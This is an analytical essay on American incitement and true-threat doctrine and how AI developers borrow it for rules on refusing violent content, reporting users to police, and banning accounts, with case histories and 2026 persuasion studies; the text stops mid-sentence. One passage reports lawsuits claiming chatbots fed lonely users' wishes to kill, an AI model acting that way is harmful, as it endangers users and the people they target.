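# Incitement and true-threat law as a model for AI rules on violent content

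## Why AI developers look to the law on violent speech

Courts have spent a century working out when a state may punish violent words. Companies that build AI chatbots now face the related problem of deciding which violent words their systems should produce. Suppose a novelist wants a speech in which a demagogue tells a hungry crowd to burn out the town's landlords, and another user wants a post telling people to bring petrol to a landlord's street address at nine tonight. The two texts could share most of their sentences. Almost everyone would grant the first request and refuse the second, but it is hard to write a rule that yields both results. It is harder still to write one that also handles the requests in between, such as those from a history student who needs a plausible pamphlet from 1932, or from a tenant who has just had an eviction notice and is typing at two in the morning.

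Lawyers have terms for what separates such cases, and AI companies have borrowed some of them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the rules for people who use its Claude models, has a section titled "Do Not Incite Violence or Hateful Behavior". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes how the maker of ChatGPT handles violence, commits the company to notifying the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Criminal and constitutional law have long used *incite* and *imminent*, and judges have argued over their meaning case by case, but a company can use the words without adopting any of the judges' reasoning.

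### What a developer decides

A developer, the company that trains a model and offers it to the public, makes three separate decisions about violent content. They are easy to confuse because all three can come up in one conversation.

One decision developers make is what a model will write in answer to a user's request (the prompt). They shape this text, called the output, through training and written instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, sets a red line against using them to "facilitate critical and high severity harms", including acts of violence; OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a revised version dated October 29, 2026. OpenAI trains its models to refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence", and to leave operational detail out of answers to neutral questions about violence. A model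 can refuse without any finding that the user has done or intends anything wrong. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent.

The developer also decides which uses to ban in its content policy, its rules on what the model may produce and what users may do with it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbid using its services for threats, intimidation or harassment, and for terrorism or violence. The usual penalty is loss of access. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained reviewers read it in context, and OpenAI closes the account if they find a serious enough breach. The user can appeal to OpenAI. Because a refusal concerns a piece of text and a ban concerns a person's conduct, either can occur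 without the other. Anthropic tells its users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. Conversely, a user planning an attack might break the rules while asking only for bus times and a street map and receiving innocent output.

A company may also make a referral, which means reporting a user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI says it keeps its criteria for referrals flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. According to Rijo, the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number.

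Some mistakes in these decisions do much more harm than others. If the model wrongly refuses to help the novelist, the novelist loses an afternoon. Wrongly referring a user to the police can bring armed officers to that person's door, and failing to make a necessary referral can lead to deaths. A legal test built for one purpose is unlikely to give the right answer in all of these decisions.

### The vocabulary

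*Incitement* is urging others to commit a crime in a way that a state may legally punish. A man who stands at a landlord's gate and shouts "Burn it down, now" to a crowd with petrol cans is inciting. The leading American definition comes from the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. Under that ruling, a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action.

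*Advocacy* alone means arguing that violence is right or necessary without directing anyone to commit a particular act now. An essay arguing that tenants are entitled to set fire to their landlords' homes is advocacy, and its author can't be prosecuted for it in the United States. Brandenburg led a Ku Klux Klan group and had spoken of vengeance that "might have to be taken". *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a commentary named after the ruling, attributes the reversal of his conviction to that conditional phrasing, which fell short of an immediate call for violence.

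*Imminence* is how soon the violence would follow the words. A call for violence "at nine tonight" meets this test, while a call for it "when the revolution comes" does not. *Likelihood* is how probable it is that the words will lead to violence. "Burn it down" is likely to do so when said to a crowd at the building's gate, but very unlikely to when posted on a blog with six readers. *Specificity* is how precisely the words identify a target, means, time or place. "Landlords should be afraid" identifies almost none of these, while a post that gives a street, house number and hour and mentions petrol is extremely specific. *Brandenburg* does not separately require specificity, but naming a house and an hour makes it much easier to show that the speaker was directing people to act soon.

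A *true threat* is a statement that conveys a serious intent to commit unlawful violence against a person or group. An example is a letter telling a landlord, "I will shoot you when you come for the rent." The writer threatens to commit the violence personally, whereas someone who incites violence wants other people to commit it. The harm begins when the landlord reads the letter.

*Mental state*, or *mens rea*, is what the speaker intended, knew or disregarded. Suppose the tenant texts the landlord a song lyric about killing landlords. The tenant may want to terrify the landlord, may realize that the text will probably do so and send it anyway, or may think they share a joke. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) held that a state must prove the speaker had some awareness of the threatening nature of the words before it can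 punish a true threat, and that *recklessness* is enough. The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry on the case, *Counterman v. Colorado*, quotes the standard, under which the speaker must have "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view the words as threatening violence. A tenant who saw that risk and sent the text anyway meets this standard, but one who thought it was a joke does not.

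*Crime-facilitating speech* is information or instructions that help someone commit a crime, such as a recipe for a firebomb, whether or not the text urges the crime or threatens anyone. It matters more for chatbots than its place in the case law would suggest. OpenAI is targeting this kind of speech when it has its models refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning".

### Three bodies of law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech. American courts presume that it protects speech, including violent speech, and let government punish only narrow categories such as incitement and true threats. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains that outside those categories, a law aimed at a chatbot's message must serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means, a test few laws pass.

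Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are lawful and "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes that include preventing disorder and crime. The European Court of Human Rights reviews whether states comply. EU law also requires member states to criminalize public provocation to terrorism and public incitement to violence or hatred against racial and religious groups. National criminal codes often go further.

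The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, binds more than 170 states. Article 19 protects expression but permits restrictions that are necessary and set out in law. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat test, a set of six factors from a UN plan of action, helps determine when such advocacy is serious enough to be a crime.

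These laws differ in structure as well as strictness. The First Amendment only limits what a government may punish, and American legislatures are free to punish less. Article 20 and the EU rules also set a minimum that states must punish. A developer usually offers much the same model in all these places, and in others with quite different ideas about speech. *That Violates My Policies* (2025), The Future of Free Speech's comparison of AI laws and company rules, covers Brazil, China, India, the Republic of Korea, the European Union and the United States.

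### Where the tests do not fit

All these tests limit what a state may punish after a person has spoken to other people. An AI company instead decides in advance what a machine may say, usually to one reader, and each of these differences matters.

The First Amendment binds the government, not private companies such as OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped writing political speeches for users, no American court would find that it had violated their First Amendment rights. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". No legislature could give a government censor that much discretion. The Amendment does, however, limit the government's power to dictate the company's rules. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that it probably protects AI output against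 government restriction, chiefly because users have a right to receive speech and to use tools to make their own, and partly because a developer that guides its model's answers resembles a publisher. The existing exceptions would still apply. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also starts from the premise that speech that is unprotected when it comes from a person remains unprotected when AI produces it.

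The law applies directly to an AI developer when a legislature regulates the company or someone sues it. Such lawsuits are no longer rare. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. It also discusses *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which a federal appeals court worried that the threat of liability "could seriously inhibit" people who want to share ideas. But when a company writes its own rules, the incitement and true-threat tests are only a model that it may copy, adapt or ignore.

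The difference in timing is less obvious and probably matters more. A judge rules after a speech and can find out who was in the crowd, what they were carrying and whether anyone started a fire. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the press should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may justly punish someone who delivers the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. A model has to respond before the words are used, knowing only the words themselves and what the user chose to say about where they will go, and a user planning arson can claim to be writing a novel.

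A judge applying *Brandenburg* also decides about one speaker, and asks how likely that person's speech is to produce violence in its setting. A developer's rule applies to everyone who sends a similar prompt, so the developer has to estimate roughly what share of them would misuse the text and how much it would help them, which the judge does not have to do. Even when 999 of every 1,000 people who send a request are innocent, it may be right to refuse it if the other person would get a working bomb, and to grant it if that person would get only a mediocre speech.

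In libel law, the number of readers matters less than why they are reading. Sunstein imagines a user, Jones, who asks ChatGPT for a libel about a neighbour and gets one. If Jones shows it to nobody, Jones has libelled nobody. Volokh considers an employer who looks up a job candidate and receives a false and damaging AI summary, and he finds that one reader is enough for liability. The two positions are compatible because Jones knows the text is invented and could do harm only by passing it on, while the employer believes it and the harm is immediate. Violent output can be dangerous in the same two ways. The post about the landlord's house is dangerous because its reader will carry it to a crowd. A long conversation that feeds a lonely user's wish to kill the landlord is dangerous because of its effect on that user, and a test designed around speakers and crowds is poorly suited to it. Noema's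 *When The AI Says To Kill* contrasts chatbots with *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that could not adapt to its reader. Jay Edelson, a lawyer who has brought suits against chatbot makers, told the magazine that what the chatbots did to some users was "more like coercion".

The tests for incitement and true threats both depend on the speaker's mental state, and it is far from clear whose mental state would count when a model writes the words.

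### Why policy writers use them anyway

With so many differences, a developer might do better to start from nothing. Few do, and the reasons are fairly good ones.

Anyone can read the legal tests for violent speech and the arguments for them, because courts explain their decisions and judges who disagree publish their reasons. *Counterman* was decided seven to two, with two dissents and a separate concurrence, so a policy writer considering a recklessness standard can read the arguments against it in the same document. OpenAI's ban on violent uses, by contrast, is one line in a list, "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", with no explanation of what falls just outside it. The Future of Free Speech has reported that vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech and on access to information, though by April 2025 it saw some models becoming more open.

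The tests can also claim to be neutral between viewpoints because courts have applied them to widely despised speakers. When the Supreme Court sided with a Klan leader in *Brandenburg*, it overruled *Whitney v. California*, a 1927 decision that had upheld the conviction of a woman who helped found a communist party, so the same rule now covers both. A company with users of every political persuasion needs rules like this in practice. Reviewers tend to apply a rule against "dangerous" rhetoric more or less broadly depending on their sympathies, and a question like "does this text tell people to go somewhere tonight and hurt someone?" leaves less room for that.

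An instruction to follow the case law would probably be too vague for a model to apply. Sunstein thinks a statute forbidding generative AI to produce any speech the First Amendment does not protect might be unconstitutionally vague, because the doctrine is too complex to be a basis for criminal liability. If a company's lawyers could not be sure what such a statute required, a model or a reviewer with a queue of flagged conversations would hardly do better. Developers can instead use narrower tests from the law, such as whether the text includes a deadline, an address, or a sign that the writer means it.

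## The American incitement test: direction, imminence and likelihood

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a state can punish a call for violence only if the violence is imminent, which is why a deadline in a violent text matters in American law. For fifty years before that ruling, the Supreme Court used a looser test. The history of that test is useful to AI developers because they are quite likely to reinvent it when deciding what their models should refuse.

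### From *Schenck* to *Brandenburg*

The looser test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Charles Schenck, the general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia, helped print 15,000 leaflets against conscription during the First World War and mail them to men due to serve. The socialists compared a conscript to a convict and told readers "Do not submit to intimidation", but they proposed only peaceful measures, such as a petition to repeal the draft law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld the convictions. He asked whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress had a right to prevent, and called this "a question of proximity and degree". Holmes conceded that the Constitution would have protected the same leaflet in ordinary times.

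Over the next three decades, courts did not require the danger to be very clear or very present. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of American Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The defendants had set no date, and the jury had found only that they meant to act "as speedily as circumstances would permit". Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for himself and three colleagues, said that a government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He adopted a formula from Learned Hand, the appeals judge in the case, under which courts would ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction on speech.

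Hand's formula amounts to an expected-harm calculation. Let G be how bad the feared event would be, p its probability, and B the damage from suppressing the speech. The government may act when p × G is greater than B. The trouble is that a large enough G makes p almost irrelevant. Vinson took the feared event to be the overthrow of the United States, and he said that even an attempt "doomed from the outset" was a sufficient evil for Congress to prevent.

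Clarence Brandenburg's case reached the Court eighteen years later. Brandenburg had invited a reporter from a Cincinnati television station to a Ku Klux Klan rally on a farm. The reporter and a cameraman filmed twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, around a burning cross, with nobody else present. Brandenburg said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress the white race, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". He also announced a march on Congress for the Fourth of July. A local station and a national network later broadcast parts of the film. Ohio prosecuted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and he received a $1,000 fine and a prison sentence of one to ten years.

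The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the statute because it punished advocacy without distinguishing it from incitement. The justices presented their test as already settled by earlier decisions, and even cited *Dennis* in support. Justice William O. Douglas, who agreed with the result, was more open about how much needed to change. He wrote that the threats in the old cases were "often loud but always puny", and that only judges wedded to the status quo had made them serious.

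Since the Court threw out the whole statute, it never worked through Brandenburg's speech element by element, and it left later judges to decide what the elements mean. Sykes (2019), in *In Defense of Brandenburg*, collects their answers. (Sykes is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, the ACLU, which represented Brandenburg.)

- **Direction.** Sykes reads "directed to" as a requirement that the speaker actually intend the crime, and considers it the main advance on "clear and present danger". Judges also look for direction in the words themselves. At a 2016 rally Donald Trump shouted "Get 'em out of here" about protesters, whom members of the crowd then manhandled, but he also said "Don't hurt 'em". A federal appeals court could not find a single word in the speech that encouraged violence.
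- **Imminence.** One appeals court held that a gap of three weeks between words and action was too long.
- **Likelihood.** Another appeals court took "likely" to mean a "high probability", and a third held that it is not enough for the violence to be foreseeable.

A prosecutor has to prove direction, imminence and likelihood under *Brandenburg*. The severity of a harm can't make up for a tiny chance of its happening, as it could under Hand's formula.

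### Hess in the street and Evers in the church

Gregory Hess was at an anti-war demonstration at Indiana University in May 1970. Between 100 and 150 people had blocked a street, and the sheriff and his deputies had cleared it by walking up it. As the sheriff passed, Hess said either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again". The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct, and the Indiana courts upheld the conviction, finding that he had meant to incite the crowd and was likely to succeed.

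The U.S. Supreme Court reversed Hess's conviction in 1973. Two witnesses had testified that Hess was facing the crowd but did not seem to be urging it back into the street, that he spoke no louder than the people around him, and that he did not appear to be addressing anyone in particular. The Court concluded that he was not advocating action to anybody, so his speech did not meet the direction requirement. It also did not meet the imminence requirement, because even on the worst reading he was advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time". The Court also found no evidence that disorder was likely to follow at once.

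Justice William Rehnquist and two colleagues dissented. Rehnquist thought that a sentence spoken loudly to a crowd could easily be an exhortation, and that it could refer to more or less immediate action against the police. He also objected to the weight the majority put on the word *later*. This was a fair objection, since the other version of the sentence contains no reference to time except *again*. The justices split six to three over a six-word sentence even though they had an agreed record and summaries of what the sheriff and two bystanders had said, which is much more context than a model has when the same sentence appears in a prompt.

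Charles Evers, the state field secretary of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), said harsher things while helping to lead a boycott of white merchants in Claiborne County, Mississippi. Several hundred black residents had voted in 1966 to boycott the merchants until local leaders met demands that included desegregated schools and black police officers. According to the county sheriff, Evers told a meeting on April 1, 1966 that people who broke the boycott would "have their necks broken" by their own people. In April 1969, three days after a police officer shot a young black man dead, Evers warned several hundred listeners that if he and others caught them in the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued, and a Mississippi judge awarded them about $1.25 million.

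In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award. The justices acknowledged that listeners might have understood Evers "as inviting an unlawful form of discipline". But most of what he said in the long speeches was a plea for black citizens to unite and use their political and economic power, and nothing outside the speeches showed that he had authorized violence. The timing of the violence also helped him. Some boycott supporters had committed violence in 1966, including firing birdshot into one man's home and throwing a brick through another's windshield. With one possible exception, these attacks came "weeks or months" after the April speech, and the trial judge found no violence after the 1969 speech. If attacks had followed, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, there would have been "a substantial question" about whether Evers was liable.

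The law therefore protected Evers partly because of what other people did or did not do after he spoke. Someone drafting the same lines for him that morning could not have known what they would do.

### When will anyone use the text?

Judging imminence requires knowing when the words will reach people who might act on them, but a model usually has only the time of drafting to go on. A user who asks on Monday for a speech telling a crowd to storm a hotel might give it that evening, save it until a police shooting has brought people into the streets, or forget about it. The draft is the same in each case. If a developer applied the imminence requirement at the time of drafting, almost every such speech would pass as protected advocacy, including one the user is saving until people are in the streets.

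Lawyers ran into a milder form of this problem with social media, where people may read a post long after its author published it. Some critics of current doctrine want courts to measure imminence from the moment when someone reads the post. Sykes considers this perhaps the most compelling of their proposals, because it preserves the idea of an audience that is about to act, but thinks its effects need further study. It would help a judge, who can find out when the rioters read the post. It doesn't help a model much, because the readers who matter are usually people whom the user will reach later, by some route that the model cannot see. (A model that has control of the user's social media account and publishes the post itself is an exception.)

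Some requests contain evidence of timing. A user may ask for a post telling people to come to a landlord's house at nine tonight, or mention that a crowd is already outside. A developer can reasonably tell its model to refuse in both cases. The absence of a deadline is much weaker evidence about timing, because a user can easily evade a rule against texts with deadlines by asking for the post without a time and adding "tonight at nine" before publishing it.

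One reason imminence matters is that delay gives other people a chance to answer the speaker. *In defense of fiery words*, from the free speech organization the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), argues along these lines that public criticism is a better antidote to dangerous rhetoric than state power. But nobody can criticize a speech in a user's chat history. Even if the user waits three weeks to publish it, its opponents will first hear it when the crowd does. The delay that protects a public speaker like Evers is therefore much less reassuring when the speech is a private draft.

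It therefore makes sense for a developer to count a close deadline heavily against a request without requiring one for refusal. A deadline also matters when a company is deciding whether to call the police, but that decision depends on evidence about the user's plans. Direction is easier to apply to a draft. It is hard to say who intends anything when a model writes the words, but a reader can usually tell whether a text instructs some audience to commit a particular act. The speech about the hotel does this whether the user delivers it tonight or in June.

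### A small chance and a billion users

Likelihood depends partly on how many people receive the words. When the justices heard argument in *Brandenburg*, three of them asked about the size of the audience, and Ohio's lawyer argued that the broadcast had made the danger clear and present. Sykes considers a statement that has a one-in-a-million chance of inciting any given person and reaches five billion people. The expected number of people incited is 5,000, and *Brandenburg* does not settle whether that counts as a high probability. Sykes would still keep the requirement strict, because almost anything on the internet could in theory reach billions of people, and a looser rule would chill a vast amount of speech.

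A generated text may reach one reader, or millions if people copy it, and the model cannot predict which. Small chances of harm also add up across all the users a developer's rule covers.

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. A model has a billion users, and in a year one in 10,000 of them asks for a rousing call to violence against a real person or group. That makes 100,000 requests. The model complies with every request, and one in every 50,000 of the texts it writes leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

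- The chance that any one text leads to an attack is 1 ÷ 50,000, or 0.002 percent.
- The expected number of attacks is 100,000 ÷ 50,000, or two a year.
- If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one attack in the year is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000, or about 86 percent.

No court would call 0.002 percent a high probability, so each of the 100,000 texts would fail the likelihood requirement, and *Brandenburg* would protect it. Yet a developer who adopted *Brandenburg* as its rule should expect two attacks a year. Refusing every request would prevent them, but it would also turn away about 99,998 other people, including novelists, historians and people venting anger. Whether refusal is justified depends mostly on the rate of one attack per 50,000 texts. If the true rate were one in five million, the same policy would prevent one attack every fifty years. Nobody has measured this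 rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

This applies Hand's formula to a whole population of users. A developer can't really avoid it, because anyone who sets one rule for a billion people accepts some expected harm, whether or not they calculate it. A refusal also burdens the user much less than a prison sentence would, so a developer can justifiably refuse at probabilities of harm that would never support a prosecution. But the old cases show the danger of choosing the formula's inputs badly. Vinson focused on the gravity of a revolution and hardly considered its probability. A company that worries about lawsuits and treats a massacre the same way will end up refusing the history student's 1932 pamphlet.

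### What the persuasion experiments measured

Likelihood depends partly on how far a conversation with a model changes what people think and do. Two large experiments from 2026 provide evidence on this, but neither measured violence or willingness to commit it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. Across the first two experiments, the AI shifted ratings by about 14 points relative to the control group. It shifted them 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, four of whom were world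 champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them and could win cash prizes.

In the last experiment, participants could give part or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

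The participants in that study had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

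Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a specific basic income proposal of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point in the stealth group, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points after the open conversation. The main obstacle to stealth persuasion was a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, 40 percent of the people in the stealth group never had a conversation in which it mentioned the subject.

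These results can't be used to estimate a rate of violence. Giving away 21 pence of a bonus is legal, cheap and pleasant, and nobody knows whether the methods that persuade people to do it would also persuade someone to burn down a house. Both teams also studied a model persuading the person it was talking to, whereas a user who requests a speech wants to persuade other people, who will read it without talking to the model. One result from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. When they limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. The AI had been winning by making about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. A short written call to arms has little room for that many claims, so one written by an AI may be no more persuasive than one by a competent human writer.

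The fading is more relevant to the legal test. If calls to violence work at all like arguments about policy, which is a large assumption, a text has most of its effect soon after someone reads it. That would give the imminence requirement some basis in psychology.

### Does *Brandenburg* protect too much?

Critics see the short interval the test allows between speech and violence as its main weakness. Stojceski, in *The Brandenburg Test and Online Radicalism*, argues that the judges of 1969 had in mind a speaker, an audience and a definite moment when words turn into action, and that online radicalization has none of these. It is slow, many people contribute to it, and much of it is coded language rather than commands. Stojceski's example is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine black worshippers in a Charleston church in 2015 after absorbing white supremacist material online. It would be very hard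 to show that whoever wrote any one page Roof read intended that attack, or that the attack was likely and imminent when the page went up.

Stojceski discusses additions to *Brandenburg* but does not want to rewrite it. One addition is a sliding scale that the legal writer Anna Rhoads proposed for speech that social media algorithms spread. If lawless action were extremely likely, a court could accept recklessness in place of intent and a longer delay in place of imminence. This would help with a post that is almost certain to start a riot next week, but not much with the pages Roof read, because almost none of their thousands of readers become killers. The likelihood for any one page is tiny, and the scale loosens the other requirements only when the likelihood is high. To hold the writers of those pages responsible, a court would have to go back to something like Hand's formula and let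 the gravity of a massacre make up for its improbability.

The study by Velez and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about slow persuasion by chatbots, but only the kind tested. Users seldom raised the subject, so the assistant had few chances to persuade them. A man who comes back every night to talk about the people he hates raises the subject himself. His conversations are closer to the open one that shifted people's views ten times as far, and nobody in the experiment had that conversation every night for eight weeks.

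Defenders of *Brandenburg* mostly answer that governments would abuse a looser test. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi suggested that the federal government might prosecute people for "incitement" if they celebrated the killing. FIRE cites her suggestion and predicts that under a weaker test, Democratic states could punish people for calling politicians who support abortion rights "murderers", and Republican states could punish people for calling Trump a "Nazi". Sykes, who spent nearly six years advising on speech laws in Africa, describes a cybercrime law that Tanzania passed in 2015 to deal with incitement and fraud, among other things. Two years later, a court used it to convict a private citizen for calling the president an "imbecile". Sykes also points out that Evers was protected by a rule the Court had made in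 a Klansman's case.

These are strong arguments about governments. Sykes also argues that violence is rare compared with the volume of talk online. That argument is weaker, because the critics are worried about the number of attacks, not the proportion of posts that lead to violence. A small proportion can still mean many attacks, as the arithmetic for a billion users shows.

A developer's position differs from Tanzania's because nobody goes to prison if its model declines to write a fourteenth pamphlet for a user who has been growing angrier for a month, and the user can still write the pamphlet alone. The company may also be able to see the whole month of conversation, whereas a court would often have only a single speech. Gradual escalation is therefore easier for a developer to deal with than for a judge, and there is a good case for dropping the strict imminence requirement when the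 only consequence is a refusal.

Political bias remains a danger. Sykes notes that the ACLU has warned against trusting private platforms to police speech fairly. Many white merchants in Claiborne County would have said that Evers was radicalizing his listeners. A developer that drops the imminence requirement therefore has more reason to keep the direction requirement, so that the model refuses to write "break their necks" but still helps with the rest of a speech supporting the boycott.

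## True threats: seriousness, target and the speaker's state of mind

The justices considered only whether Charles Evers had incited violence when he told a crowd "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants were suing over lost sales, so the justices did not have to decide whether a shopper who heard Evers could have felt threatened. Unlike incitement law, which deals with what a speaker gets other people to do, true-threat law deals with how the words affect the person they are aimed at. Its definition does not require a crowd or imminent violence.

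### Fear without a plan

Courts take their definition of a true threat from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about a Virginia law that made it a felony to burn a cross in order to intimidate someone. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the speaker "means to communicate a serious expression of an intent" to commit unlawful violence, but does not have to intend to carry it out. A ban on threats protects people from the fear of violence, the disruption that fear causes, and the chance that the violence will happen.

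Most of that harm comes before anyone could act on the threat. A landlord who reads "I will shoot you when you come for the rent" may stop collecting the rent, change the locks and send the children to stay with relatives, whether or not the tenant owns a gun. One federal appeals court upheld a man's conviction for threatening the President even though he could not have carried out the threat.

This makes it fairly easy for a developer to decide how a model should handle a user who asks for a message to frighten a neighbour and adds "obviously I'd never do it". The user has admitted that the purpose is to cause fear, which is the main thing the law is meant to prevent, so the disclaimer is not a defence. The model can refuse without anyone judging whether the user is dangerous.

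Under the Virginia statute in *Black*, burning a cross was enough by itself to show an intent to intimidate, unless the defendant proved otherwise. O'Connor and three colleagues found this provision unconstitutional because it let a jury convict without considering where the burning took place or who was meant to see it. Klan members also burn crosses at their own gatherings as a sign of shared ideology, so the act alone doesn't establish a threat. The same objection applies to an automated filter that treats "I'll kill you" as a threat wherever the phrase appears.

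### What the recipient would understand

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the defendant's conviction because of the context in which he spoke. In August 1966, Watts, then eighteen, joined a discussion of police brutality at a rally by the Washington Monument. An Army investigator heard him say that he had to report for his draft physical and would not go. Watts added that if the Army ever armed him, "the first man I want to get in my sights" would be President Lyndon Johnson. A jury convicted him under a 1917 law against threatening the President.

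The Court reversed Watts's conviction and called his remark "political hyperbole". He had made it during a political debate, and the threat depended on his entering the Army, which he vowed would never happen. According to his lawyer, he and the crowd had laughed. The same sentence in a prompt would include the condition but give a model no information about how the speaker and crowd reacted.

A threat can also contain no threatening words. In *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette, Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered posters about doctors who performed abortions. Gunmen had killed three such doctors, David Gunn, George Patterson and John Britton, in 1993 and 1994. Before each murder, activists had circulated a "WANTED" or "unWANTED" poster about the victim.

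The American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA) was founded by activists who had broken with campaigners who condemned the killings. In January 1995 it released a similar poster, headed "GUILTY", which named thirteen doctors as "the Deadly Dozen" and gave several of their home addresses. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. ACLA later released a poster about another doctor, Robert Crist, and supplied material for a website that listed about 200 people as abortionists. The site greyed out the names of the wounded and struck through the names of the dead.

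The doctors sued and won before a jury. A three-judge panel overturned the verdict, reasoning that ACLA had at most drawn the attention of violent strangers to the doctors. A larger panel then restored ACLA's liability by six to five, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Appeals court deems anti-abortion site threat* reported. Judge Pamela Rymer, writing for the majority, asked whether a reasonable person would foresee that the people receiving a statement would take it as a serious expression of intent to harm them. She agreed that neither poster contained an overt threat, but found one in the sequence of "poster followed by murder", which both ACLA and the doctors knew about. Evers's speeches had no such history, since nobody connected with the NAACP had broken a boycott-breaker's neck, and the people he was warning kept shopping.

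Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting, accepted Rymer's definition but thought the evidence did not meet it. He argued that a true threat warns of violence the speaker controls. Telling people they will be robbed if they walk through some part of town after dark is only advice, unless the speaker or an associate will do the robbing. The distinction is useful, but the majority had a good answer in this case. ACLA knew how frightening the posters were and published more of them, and a doctor who received one had little reason to care which activist would shoot.

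A user could ask a model to lay out such a poster with a doctor's name, photograph, home address and the word "GUILTY". A rule against violent language would allow it. The model's training data may include the 1990s murders, but it can't include posters that appeared in the user's town last month. A developer therefore has reason to treat an accusation combined with a private person's home address as a warning sign, even when the text mentions no violence.

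### What the speaker has to know

O'Connor's definition was ambiguous about the speaker's state of mind. Its phrase "means to communicate" could mean that the speaker must want the recipient to be afraid, or only that the speaker must intend to send the words. *"True Threats" and the Issue of Intent*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, described how this ambiguity led lower courts to read *Black* in contradictory ways, so that a statement could be protected in one jurisdiction and criminal in another.

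The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the matter in 2015, in *Elonis v. United States*. After his wife left him, Anthony Elonis posted violent rap lyrics on Facebook about her, his co-workers, a kindergarten class and an FBI agent, often with disclaimers that the lyrics were "fictitious". He was convicted under a federal statute that bans threats but doesn't specify a mental state. According to Levine (2015), most federal appeals courts had already considered what mental state the statute required, and all but two of those had accepted negligence, meaning that a reasonable person would have found the words threatening. The Court held that negligence was not enough. But the justices relied on general principles of criminal law and avoided the First Amendment question, according to *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The ruling therefore left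 open what the Constitution required of state threat laws.

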